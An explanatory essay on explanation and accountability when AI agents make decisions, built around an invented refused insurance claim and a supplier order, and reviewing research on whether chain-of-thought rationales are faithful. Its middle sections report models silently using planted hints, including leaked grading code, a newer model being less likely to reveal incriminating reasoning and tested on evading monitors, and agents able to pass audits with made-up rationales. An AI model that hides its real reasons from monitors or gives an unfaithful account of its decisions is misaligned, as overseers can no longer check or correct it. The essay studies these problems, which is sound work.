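# When AI agents' reasons are recorded but no person understands them: explanation, accountability and audit

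## What it means for a reason to be recorded, understood and answered for

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools such as databases, payment systems or code. Most current agents plan those steps with a large language model, a program trained on text. Organisations have begun to use several agents on one task. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which specialised agents divide a problem, share a memory and pass results to one another, with examples from customer service, financial risk management and simulated search and rescue. An agentic workflow is a piece of an organisation's work that one or more agents carry out, with or without people at some of the steps.

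Software that runs such a workflow can store every message and action, often with a sentence or two from the agent on why it acted. An organisation may therefore have a written reason for each step of a decision but no employee who can explain the outcome. Computer scientists tend to treat this as a problem of explanation, while philosophers and scholars of public administration tend to treat it as one of responsibility. It is both, and solving one does not necessarily solve the other.

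### A refused insurance claim

In this invented case, a household insurer handles claims through an agentic workflow. Ruth Hallam finds her kitchen flooded one morning, pays a plumber and claims £9,400. An orchestrator (the agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results) sends the claim through four agents. The evidence agent collects photographs, invoices and past claims. The policy agent reads the contract, which covers a sudden escape of water and excludes damage from a slow leak. The fraud agent produces a risk score between 0 and 1, and the payment agent releases or refuses the money.

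Work moves between the agents by handoff, the passing of a task and its context from one agent to another or to a person. The plumber wrote on the invoice that a corroded joint gave way overnight. The evidence agent shortens this to "corroded joint". The policy agent receives the short version, associates corrosion with slow leaks and marks the exclusion as probable. Hallam put the wrong date on her form, and the fraud agent returns a score of 0.62. Neither result would stop the payment alone, but the payment agent has a rule to refuse whenever a probable exclusion coincides with a score above 0.6, so it refuses. Hallam is told by letter that her policy does not cover the damage, and she rings to ask why.

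All of this is in the trace, the time-ordered record of the run's inputs, messages, tool calls, outputs and reasoning text. For each step, the trace also holds a recorded rationale, the passage that gives the agent's reason for what it did. The employee who takes Hallam's call sees only the letter and a status code. Her supervisor could open the trace, which has some sixty entries, but has never had to read a trace. The manager who approved the workflow knows what each agent is for but nothing about this claim. An engineer could follow the entries line by line without knowing whether corrosion is a good reason to refuse to pay for a burst pipe.

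### Four states of a reason

People conflate several things when they say there was a reason for a decision. A reason exists in the system if it helped to produce the outcome, as the shortened invoice did. The organisation has recorded the reason if the trace contains text that states it. Someone understands it if she can say why the claim failed and what would have made it succeed. Someone answers for it if she gives it as the insurer's own reason to a person entitled to ask, and accepts the consequences if it turns out to be a bad one.

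None of these guarantees the others. An agent's text may leave out the factor that moved the outcome, or include one that did not, which is the problem of faithfulness. A manager may sign for a refusal that she does not understand. In Hallam's case the trace contains the reason, but no person understands it. No component has malfunctioned, and an inspector who checked only that the log was complete would find nothing wrong. *If AI agents are doing the work, who’s understanding?* (2026), a trade-press essay in Frontier Enterprise, describes a history of fifty agent-to-agent calls as technically complete and, for most purposes, incomprehensible. The essay does not measure how many people could follow fifty calls, so the number is only an illustration. But it is right that an organisation may be able to produce evidence of what happened while its people cannot explain why it happened or whether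 it was reasonable.

A reason in this condition is socially absent, meaning that it is in the record but no person can state it, defend it under questioning or revise it. To state the reason, someone has to explain in her own words how it applies to this claim; reading the status code aloud is not enough. To defend it, she has to answer Hallam's obvious objection that a joint which gives way overnight is not a slow leak, and for that she needs to know that the policy agent never received the word "overnight". Revising it takes authority as well as knowledge. An employee who spots the error but can only resubmit the claim to the same agents with the same invoice cannot revise the reason. One person need not have all of these abilities, but the people who have them must be able to find each other while Hallam is still waiting for an answer, which is difficult in a large firm.

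### Finding causes and conveying them

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt that the insurer could meet its difficulty by sending Hallam the trace. His survey, which drew on more than 250 social science publications, separates two processes that are both called explanation. In the cognitive process, somebody infers the causes of an event and selects a few of them as the explanation. In the social process, an explainer transfers knowledge to another person until that person has enough to understand the causes. Extracting a causal chain and displaying it is what Miller calls causal attribution. The viewer might build an explanation from the chain, but nobody has given her one, and with most AI models he thinks it unreasonable to expect a layperson to interpret the chain, however designers present it. If the insurer sent Hallam the trace's sixty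 entries, she would have to work out the explanation herself.

They would also leave out her question. People usually ask why an event happened rather than something else they had expected. Miller calls the event the fact and the expected alternative the foil. If Hallam wants to know why the insurer refused her claim rather than paying it, the answer is the rule about probable exclusions and scores above 0.6. If she means "rather than sending someone to look at the pipe", the answer might be that nobody built that option into the workflow. If she means "rather than refusing my neighbour, whose pipe burst in the same frost", it might be that the neighbour's plumber did not mention corrosion. The trace is the same in each case, but a person on the telephone can find out which answer Hallam needs.

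Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions have no foil. On their view, these questions ask about a plain fact and call for an unbroken causal chain, usually because the questioner is curious how the fact fits into the world. An engineer debugging the workflow may well want the whole chain, but a customer with a wet kitchen probably does not. The shorter contrastive answer is easier to give her and more useful to her.

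A useful explanation also depends on the explainer having the right context. In *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2020) imagine a cash machine with two agents, one that takes the customer's input and a parser that turns it into a number. A customer types "one hundred" in letters and the parser fails. The parser can report only that it found an alphabetical character at the start of the string, which is correct but doesn't help anyone decide what to do next. The agent that dealt with the customer has the context to see that she should retype the amount in digits. Hallam's policy agent, like the parser, lacks the context it needs. "Corrosion, therefore probably a slow leak" is a fair inference from the two words it received, but only someone who has seen the invoice can tell what is wrong with it.

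Sometimes the relevant context lies outside the software. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) treats explanation as something two parties work out together. It describes a seller at a cloud-computing company who checks an AI tool's recommended price against a full set of technical explanations, finds them sound, submits the bid and loses it. She needed to know how other sellers had handled such recommendations and whether the client had budget limits that the model did not cover. The scenario is a composite inspired by incidents that interviewees described, so it illustrates the gap but does not show how common it is.

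Another agent might be able to explain the refusal to Hallam. Miller aims to help engineers build agents that explain themselves to people, and a well-made one might ask Hallam what she had expected and tell her about the corroded joint. That would help her, but she rang to object to the refusal as well as to learn its causes, and she wants the insurer to have to reply.

### Answering to a forum

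*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) addresses that further demand. The article is about European Union institutions, but its definition applies to firms without much trouble. It defines accountability, in a narrow sense, as a relation between an actor and a forum. A forum is whoever has a claim to the account, such as a customer, a board, a regulator, a court or a parliament. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum may ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may suffer consequences. The exchange normally has three stages, in which the actor informs the forum, the two sides debate, and the forum judges.

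Bovens denies that transparency amounts to accountability, since an organisation can open its files without any particular forum scrutinising them. An insurer might publish every trace and still have nobody who could answer questions. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" because it covers ombudsmen, many of whom cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. On this view, Hallam alone is a rather weak forum. She can question and judge the insurer, but she can do little to it except take her business elsewhere. A complaint to an ombudsman or a court would add the possibility of consequences, whatever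 the law separately requires the insurer to tell her.

The duty is to explain and to justify, and an organisation can do one while seeming to do both. A justification, as Miller uses the word, gives grounds for thinking a decision good and need not describe how anyone reached it. The insurer's complaints department could read the policy afresh, notice the exclusion for slow leaks and write to Hallam defending the refusal, without discovering that the workflow lost a word from the invoice. She would then be arguing with a case composed after the decision. If the department instead admits that it does not know why the claim was refused, there is an accountability gap, because someone is answerable for the decision but nobody can give the forum a reason it can examine.

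### Many hands, the responsibility gap and tracing

Organisations had similar trouble long before they had AI agents. Bovens takes the term "the problem of many hands" from a 1980 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. It describes how so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, or whom to call to account. Committees draft a rule, other officials amend it, and the people who had the idea leave before its faults appear. According to Bovens, the organisation's conduct then results from the interplay of traditions and decisions that cannot be traced to anyone.

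Bovens lists four ways round the problem: a forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body, start with the person at the top, pick any member to stand for all, or judge each individual by what he or she did. Holding the organisation to account is the natural route for Hallam, who would complain about the insurer and would not care which agent had shortened the invoice. It settles who should pay her but not why the claim failed, so it does little for the next customer with a corroded joint. Bovens considers individual accountability much more adequate morally, but it also depends most on someone being able to reconstruct each contribution. An inquiry can ask the members of a committee what they meant, but only agents handled the claim between the plumber's invoice and Hallam's letter.

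*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) raises a different worry, about machines that learn. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that this rule fails for learning machines because the manufacturer or operator is in principle unable to predict their future behaviour, and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he regards as unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ways of ascribing responsibility cannot bridge. This gap is wider than Hallam's because it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible. In Hallam's case, a person could have foreseen that a system which shortens documents will sometimes drop a word that matters, and the insurer is plainly answerable but has nobody able to give the answer.

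Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point to a prominent response to such gaps, the theory of meaningful human control that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. The theory has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that a system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Tracing concerns the people behind the system, not its logs. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame her for those effects, given her role. This extends the familiar judgement that drunk drivers are responsible for a crash they could no longer prevent, because they chose earlier to drink. The purpose of tracing is partly preventive. A military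 commander who follows the approved procedure for an autonomous weapon still fails the condition if she cannot assess how it will behave where she sends it, or does not regard what it does as her own responsibility.

The manager who approved the insurer's workflow might well meet the condition. She knows what the agents do and that they will sometimes refuse a valid claim, and she accepts that customers may blame her when that happens. She still cannot tell Hallam anything about the joint. On a stricter reading, understanding the possible effects includes knowing how a shortened invoice can combine with a wrong date, and few managers would meet that standard. Both readings require a person who understands the system and her own position, but leave open whether anybody must understand the individual decision.

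### Why a responsible person needs reasons

Baum and colleagues argue that somebody must answer for many decisions. In their example, a human-resources manager named Herbert makes the final choice among job applicants, using a system that recommends whom to reject. The system recommends rejecting April, who is Black, because of her race and gender. The system is officially accredited and doesn't explain its recommendation. Herbert has no cause for suspicion, so he rejects her. Is he responsible for discriminating against her?

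The answer depends on the epistemic condition, a widely discussed requirement on moral responsibility: a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the relevant description. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but has no means of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible only for the rejection. If the system had given April's college, hobbies and postcode as its reasons, Herbert might have recognised a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and could have checked how the system had ranked similar candidates. Baum and colleagues claim only that reasons give him a chance to look for the bias, not that he would certainly find it.

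Baum and colleagues then change the case so that Herbert disagrees with the system. He had placed April among his top three, on good but inconclusive grounds, and the system leaves her out. The system may have a bias or a bug, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon move on to better jobs. Without reasons, Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he overrules the system or gives way. They argue that this creates a dilemma for any company that leaves the final decision to a person. If the person and the system agree, the recommendation was pointless. If they disagree and the person's own grounds are inconclusive, the missing explanation undermines the responsibility the person was there to bear.

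The first half of the dilemma seems overstated, because agreement from an independent and reliable source gives Herbert better grounds for confidence. The second half is harder to escape. He might trust whichever of the two has been right more often, and Baum and colleagues grant that this sometimes helps. But the two may have equally good records, and in hiring it is difficult to establish who was right. Baum and colleagues also accept that a company may do without a responsible human where decisions take a fraction of a second or where little is at stake, as with film recommendations. Their argument is philosophical and does not show that managers who receive reasons decide better.

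It also does not cover a whole agentic workflow, because Baum and colleagues restrict it to a decision-maker who relies on one system, with no other AI involved. Suppose the insurer now puts someone like Herbert at the payment step and shows him the payment agent's output and the reason for it, which is a probable exclusion and a fraud score above 0.6. He still cannot know that he is refusing a valid claim, because the mistake happened two handoffs earlier. If the epistemic condition is sound, he needs the reasons behind that reason, back to the plumber's invoice, in a form he can understand before he decides.

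### The difference from a black box

The older complaint about AI is that nobody can see how it works. Baum and colleagues describe a black box as a system whose users can often see the inputs and outputs but can neither access nor understand what happens in between. Even the developers of a neural network usually cannot follow its workings, because it does not represent information in symbols that a person could read. Researchers on explainable AI therefore try to produce an explanation where none existed.

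In Hallam's case, readable sentences already exist for every step, and more of them would not help her. The insurer lacks a person with the time to read the record, enough knowledge of software and insurance to judge it, and the authority to act on what she finds. The older problem also remains, because the language model inside each agent is still a black box. Zhu and colleagues write that one of the main risks of agentic systems is that people largely cannot observe how agents break down goals and choose among paths. A fluent rationale may therefore be false. The two problems need different remedies. Even if researchers made every model in the insurer's workflow transparent, the employee on the telephone would still see only a letter and a status code.

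## What an agent's record contains and whether the stated reason is the real one

People, models and ordinary software each wrote parts of the trace of Ruth Hallam's claim. It reads as one document, but some parts are better evidence than others. The entries the policy agent left when it marked her exclusion as probable show the differences.

### The layers of one agent's record

The record opens with what the agent received, in this case the shortened invoice and the contract passages the software retrieved. Other people and programs wrote this material, and the logging software copies it before the model runs. A complete copy proves what the agent received, but not that the material was accurate or that the agent used it.

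The system instructions are the standing text that sets out the model's task and limits. The insurer's developers wrote them, perhaps months earlier, and the software attaches them to every request. If the log stores the version in force that day, the instructions show what the insurer asked for, but not whether the model complied.

Next the model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. The log proves that the model produced these words before its answer. Many readers go further and treat them as an account of how the model decided. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also regarded it as a way to make models interpretable. Among medical papers the figure was 16 of 42. The insurer may not have the full chain of thought. According to *Hint-based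 CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from the safety research group Redwood Research, the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models that it tested return only a summary of their reasoning.

The model writes a tool call, such as a search of the contract for "corrosion", and the contract database returns the text. This result is usually the strongest evidence in the record of what happened outside the model, because the model did not write it.

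The model writes its stated reason with its decision or just afterwards, usually because the developers' template has a field for one. The entry proves that the model offered this reason. A person or another model may also write a summary after the run. A reader who has the trace can check the summary against it, but Hallam, whose refusal letter is such a summary, doesn't have the trace.

All these layers concern the agent. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes an audit trail, which shows what happened, when and with whose approval, from a decision trail, which also shows what a human reviewer saw and what they accepted, changed or questioned. Nobody reviewed Hallam's claim, so the insurer has no human review to record.

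### A log entry, field by field

The policy agent's entry might look like this.

| Field | Content | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:07 | Observation by the logging software |
| Input | "Corroded joint. Claim £9,400." | Observation of what the agent received |
| Instructions | Policy check, version 12 | Observation |
| Tool call | Search contract for "corrosion leak" | Observation that the agent made the call |
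| Tool result | Clause 4.2 excludes damage from a slow leak | Observation of what the database returned |
| Chain of thought | "Corrosion is gradual, so this was probably a slow leak." | Model's claim |
| Decision | Exclusion probable | Observation that the agent gave this output |
| Confidence | 0.81 | Model's claim |
| Rationale | "Clause 4.2 applies because the joint corroded over time." | Model's claim |

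In this log, the model wrote the confidence figure of 0.81 in the same way as it wrote the sentence below. The figure is easy to mistake for a measurement because it sits in a numeric field. For the input, the software recorded that the agent received the words "corroded joint", but it did not check the pipe itself.

The rationale contains two claims, that the pipe corroded over time and that this is why the agent marked the exclusion. A plumber could check the first, but checking the second takes an experiment.

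### The test of faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a recorded rationale reports the factors that in fact produced the decision. Nobody can read those factors off the text, so researchers change one of them and see what happens. They run a case, add or alter a single item, run the case again, and keep the cases in which the decision changed. The item presumably caused the change, so they look for it in the rationale. The result is a rate:

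faithfulness rate = changed decisions whose rationale names the factor ÷ all changed decisions

Suppose the insurer reruns 200 old claims after adding a note from a claims handler who suspects a slow leak. The policy agent's decision changes in 40 of them, and in 10 of those 40 the rationale mentions the note. The rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. The rate excludes the other 160 claims because the note had no visible effect on those decisions.

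Language models also vary from one run to the next. If repeating the 200 claims unchanged would have changed 8 decisions, then the note did not cause about 8 of the 40 changes, and a rationale that left it out in those cases was correct. If none of those 8 rationales mentioned the note, the corrected rate is 10/32, about 31 per cent. The rate also does not show how often the note affected decisions. Here it changed up to 30 of the 200 decisions without the agent mentioning it. An agent that changed only four decisions and mentioned the note in one of them would also score 25 per cent, with far fewer customers affected.

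A rationale can also name a factor that did not affect the decision. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test for this. The researcher builds new inputs around the factor identified as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the model behaves as its reasoning implies. If corrosion was the policy agent's reason, replacing "corroded joint" with "cracked joint" should remove the exclusion, and if the exclusion stays, corrosion was not decisive.

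Other tests alter the chain of thought itself. If a researcher can delete a step without changing the answer, that step probably did not contribute to it, at least on that occasion. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether written steps are necessary and sufficient for the answer in 16 leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. It finds that how developers train a model matters more than its size.

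### How often models mention what influenced them

Turpin and colleagues made the test well known in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features, such as an answer attributed to a supposed expert, to difficult reasoning tasks. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. A forum critique, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, takes this to refute the simple picture in which the question produces the chain and the chain produces the answer. The result does not show how much the chain contributes to the answer.

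Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions. One was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another was an answer placed in what looked like leaked grading code. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25 per cent of the cases where they had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a chain is complete.

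Young then tested the six hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of those cases, so the low figures for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 do not hold for reasoning models in general.

His comparison of the thinking text with the answer text matters more for designing a log. A keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5 per cent of the thinking text but only 28.6 per cent of the answer text. Keyword searches are crude, and a model may mention a hint without relying on it. Still, an insurer that stores only the final rationale may be discarding most of the passages in which the model mentions what influenced it.

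Anthropic later wrote, in documents accompanying several Claude models, that tests of this kind had stopped working because newer models hardly used the hints. The Redwood post disputes this. Its author tried the hints on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed some. GPT-5 mentioned the hints it followed fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did, although they followed wrong hints more than most models.

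All thirty models also disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones. The author counts a chain of thought as faithful only if it both mentions the hint and depends on it. The median gap was 34 percentage points by that measure and about 21 for mentions alone. Some of the gap is an artefact, since a model that fails a question once may solve it unaided on a second attempt. When the author dropped questions that a model could sometimes solve without the hint, the 34-point gap fell to 19. The remaining gap is a problem for organisations because people seldom query a decision that looks right.

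These percentages are rough. The post's author had to judge the newer closed models on summaries of their reasoning, and the summariser may have left out mentions of the hint. He also could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. One likely cause is the choice of judge, the model that decides whether each chain of reasoning acknowledges the hint. Claude 3 Opus rated the same transcripts as much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Young reports a similar problem. His three methods of classifying 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. A comparison between models under one judge is more informative than any single rate.

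Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text has to compress what happens inside the model. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. They also drew many chains for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 chains and a professor's hint, the rate was close to 90 per cent for one small model, but extra chains barely helped with hints in the metadata. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful matters less to Hallam than to a researcher who wants to know whether chains of thought are worth reading, because Hallam gets only one rationale and the factor is missing from it either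 way.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

A model can use a professor's tip without writing out any reasoning. Harder reasoning may be different, because the model needs to write out its steps, as a person needs paper for long division. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), a reply to Anthropic. It gave three models maths questions that were too hard for them, each with a clue to the answer. If a model answered correctly, it had presumably used the clue. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer outright and others took several steps to decode. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without a chain of thought. It found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its reasoning nor mentioned the clue.

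METR used a looser standard than Anthropic. It accepted a chain of thought that set out every major step, even if the model misdescribed where the information came from. In one of METR's illustrations, a model attributes a calculation to a dream. When METR required the model to mention the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. The looser standard may suit an engineer looking for misconduct, but a customer who asks where a figure came from needs the stricter one.

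METR also had another model read each question, chain and answer, without seeing the clue, and guess whether the first model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that did not. That accuracy is good, but people would still have to separate real cases from false alarms. If one decision in a hundred rested on a hidden clue, the same detector would flag about 99 of the 100 real cases in 10,000 decisions, along with some 376 false alarms.

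Later models show the same pattern. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families on 60 questions each. With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points to 38, the figure for GPT-5.5. When the hint required a calculation, such as turning letters into numbers, combining them and taking the remainder after division by 4, the difference was no more than 5 points for any model. Dhoot notes that the models may not have tried to decode the harder hints, so the result doesn't prove that a hard task makes a model more open about its reasons.

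This is only partly reassuring for claims handling, because a current model can probably infer "slow leak" from "corroded joint" without writing anything down. Much routine office work may also require no written reasoning, and the written reason is least dependable for such work.

The newest models may also be harder to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports lower monitorability than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability means how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect behaviour of concern. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it is weak evidence about insurance claims. OpenAI also calls preserving monitorability a core research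 goal. But a firm that upgrades its model can't assume that the logged reasoning improves too.

### Legibility

A rationale can report the real factors in a form that no employee can follow. Suppose the policy agent had written "corr > grad; 4.2 p; excl". That might be faithful, but the employee on the telephone could not use it. Hint experiments do not measure legibility. In most of them, another model reads the chain of thought, and it may understand text that a person cannot.

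*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models' reasoning text may eventually drift away from natural language. Dhoot says his encouraging results hold only if this does not happen, because a model could need its written reasoning and still write it in a form that no outsider can decode. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

A change in design could reduce how much reasoning appears as text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) concerns looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one written word and the next. The safety experts Fortune quotes feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all, though they did not necessarily think it made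 Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

When providers return a summary instead of the chain of thought, the insurer gets clear prose even if the original was hard to read, but cannot check what the summary left out.

### Explaining an agent from its trace

Software can also turn a long trace into an explanation after the agent has acted. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents such a tool and compares it with simply giving the trace to a language model and asking for an explanation.

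The tool first splits the agent's goal into separate requirements. For each requirement at each step, it records whether the agent acts as though the requirement is settled, whether the agent's own text supports that, and whether anything from outside, such as a search result, supports it. Every "yes" must point to an entry in the trace. Each of the eight combinations of answers has a label. For example, the label is "ungrounded" if the agent treats a requirement as settled and nothing supports it, and "missed external evidence" if a search returned the relevant fact but the agent carried on as though the requirement were open. A language model then writes the explanation from this structured report alone.

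Vineis and colleagues tested the tool on 548 traces of agents that answered questions with the help of web search and other tools. An annotator built a reference report by hand for each of 32 traces. On average, the tool's reports matched 81.6% of the reference, while those from a language model that filled in the same form directly matched 6.1%. One wrong detail made a whole item count as a miss, which probably exaggerates the difference.

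Human raters gave 97 per cent of the tool's finished explanations a positive rating overall, against 31 per cent of those from the direct method. They rated 73 per cent of the direct explanations positively for completeness, yet the evaluation found 46 per cent unfaithful to the trace. The 32 traces came from only 12 questions, none of them a business decision, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But they suggest that asking a chatbot to explain the log is a poor way to answer Hallam.

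A tool of this kind could help the insurer. One requirement in her case is to establish whether the water escaped suddenly. The policy agent treated that as settled because of its own remark that corrosion is gradual. The tool would probably label this step "self-grounded", which would show an employee that only the agent's own text supported it. However, Vineis and colleagues count self-grounded steps as consistent, so an employee who looked only at the list of mismatches would miss the problem.

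The tool can explain only what the log contains. The word "overnight" disappeared before the policy agent started, so that agent's trace doesn't show the loss. The tool also has no access to the model's internal workings. If the chain of thought gives the wrong reason for the agent's decision, even an explanation that matches the trace perfectly will repeat the error.

### Controls that require a logged reason

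Industry bodies have begun to require these records. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a set of controls for multi-agent systems. One control, *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, requires a system to record the tools used in each agent action and the inputs and rationale that led to it. The organisation must also keep these records in a form that people can review. Without such a record, an insurer could not start to investigate Hallam's complaint.

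An assessor can confirm that the rationale field contains text and that the firm keeps the files. A strict assessor might take the rationale "leading to" the action to mean the true one. But neither of the control's two assessment requirements includes comparing the text with the agent's behaviour, so an agent that made up a plausible rationale for every action could pass.

Part of an agent's rationale can be written so that a program can check it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) splits a rationale into a short free text and typed claims, such as "the trade's risk is within the limit". In the paper's simulation, a trader agent proposes trades and a risk-manager agent checks some or all of the claims. When the trader sent no claims, approvals of borderline but acceptable trades collapsed. Much of that drop came from the simulation's design, because the risk manager's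 rules made it reject borderline trades it could not verify.

The insurer could use the same format. A program can confirm that clause 4.2 exists, that the search returned it and that the input contained the word "corroded". But the policy agent could still have marked the exclusion for some other reason. To find out, the insurer would have to run the claim again with a different word in the invoice.

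## How a decision made by several agents can lack a single reason

Even if every agent in a workflow records a faithful, readable reason for its own step, the record may not explain why the workflow as a whole acted as it did. Part of the reason may have been lost between two agents, as the word "overnight" was in Hallam's claim. Perhaps no agent decided the matter at any step. Or the agents' judgements may contradict each other once software combines them.

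### What happens to a reason at a handoff

In another invented case, a manufacturer uses an agentic workflow to order valves from a small foundry. A research agent checks the foundry's finances and finds that the foundry made a profit last year, that the auditor accepted the accounts but noted that the value of unsold stock was only an estimate, and that a local newspaper reported late wages in the spring. The agent concludes that the foundry is probably sound, with about a one in ten chance of failing before it delivers.

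The research agent must now choose what to pass on. Sending everything would be slow and expensive, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The agent's instructions mention accounts, so it keeps the accounts and drops the newspaper report. The agent that receives its message gets no sign that the report existed.

The finding about the auditor is then compressed to "audited accounts, profitable". Both parts are true, but a reader can no longer see that the profit depends on an estimate of the stock. In the same message, "probably sound" becomes "financially sound", because the agents' template has a field for a verdict but none for a probability.

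The finance agent reads "financially sound" and approves an advance payment of £60,000. Its recorded rationale, that the foundry is financially sound, faithfully reports why it approved the payment. A reviewer agent then compares the approval with the file, finds the same words there, and passes it. A judgement with a one in ten chance of being wrong now looks like a fact that two agents have confirmed.

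A qualification is more likely to be lost in a longer chain of agents. If it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each handoff, independently of the other handoffs, it has about a 66 per cent chance of surviving four.

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, observes that groups of agents lose context at handoffs and treat compressed summaries as authoritative. People lose context too, but shared history and informal correction preserve some of it. A finance manager might remember the newspaper story, or ring the researcher to ask how sure she was. An agent has only the text and tools that the software gives it. Designers can avoid repeated summaries by letting agents read from a common memory instead of passing messages along a chain, but Liu warns that the whole group can then adopt a mistake in that memory as a working assumption.

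### Contextual transaction cost

Liu brings these losses together in one measure. The idea adapts the work of the economists Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson, who asked when one way of coordinating work costs more than another. In their theories the costs come from activities such as searching, bargaining, monitoring and enforcing contracts. Contextual transaction cost is the cost of making the context of a task usable across the boundaries between agents. For a single event in a trace, such as one message, it is:

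cost of an event = w₁τ + w₂H + w₃C + w₄D + w₅V + w₆G

τ is the burden of text and delay, and H is the handoff itself. C is compression loss, such as the missing remark about the stock. D is semantic drift, a change of meaning such as from "probably sound" to "financially sound". V is the work of verifying what arrives, and G is the burden of governing the step. The w's weight these items, and the cost of a run is the sum over all its events.

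The equation adds items that have no common unit, such as seconds of delay and lost meaning, so any total depends heavily on the weights. It is more useful as a list of what to look for. Liu argues that dividing a task among agents helps when the added gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking exceed the added contextual cost, computing cost and governance risk.

Liu explored that comparison in a simulation of 8,000 artificial office tasks. Each task had scores for seven properties, among them complexity, ambiguity, risk and how easily it splits into parts. The simulation put every task through seven ways of organising the work and scored each by its collective efficiency:

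efficiency = quality × probability of success ÷ (1 + λ × cost)

The cost covers computing, checking, management and contextual transaction cost, and λ is the weight given to it. The table shows the average difference from a single agent on the same tasks.

| Organisation | How the work moves | Efficiency | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Agents debate in free text | −12.69 | −24.0 points |
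| Hierarchy | A manager agent divides and combines the work | −7.92 | −11.6 points |
| Pipeline | Each agent passes its result to the next | −4.28 | −5.3 points |
| Market | Agents take on parts under structured contracts | +0.03 | +5.8 points |
| Shared memory | Agents read and write a common store | +7.60 | +19.5 points |
| Adaptive | An orchestrator picks the arrangement to suit the task | +11.43 | +23.2 points |

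The committee, the hierarchy and the pipeline, which copy familiar human arrangements, performed worst. In free-text debate, a single agent was most efficient, whether the agents' errors were closely or only loosely correlated. Average efficiency fell from 18.18 in the quarter of runs with the lowest contextual cost to 1.56 in the quarter with the highest. Much of that fall follows from the definition of efficiency, which divides by contextual cost. The small rise to 19.46 in the second-lowest quarter is more informative, because it suggests that some coordination brings enough benefit to outweigh its contextual cost.

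Liu then ran real models on small tasks in software repair, document question answering, legal review and literature synthesis. Of the 80 runs, 48 used commercial models and 32 used open ones. With the commercial models, a single agent succeeded every time and had by far the highest efficiency score, 81.44. A pipeline with three handoffs succeeded in 83 per cent of runs and scored 39.94 for efficiency. Shared memory produced slightly better work than the single agent (94.06 against 92.04 for quality), but its efficiency score was only 45.11 because it needed so much more coordination. The two arrangements that had done best in the simulation were thus less efficient than the single agent in these runs. With the weaker open models, extra agents raised quality but still reduced efficiency.

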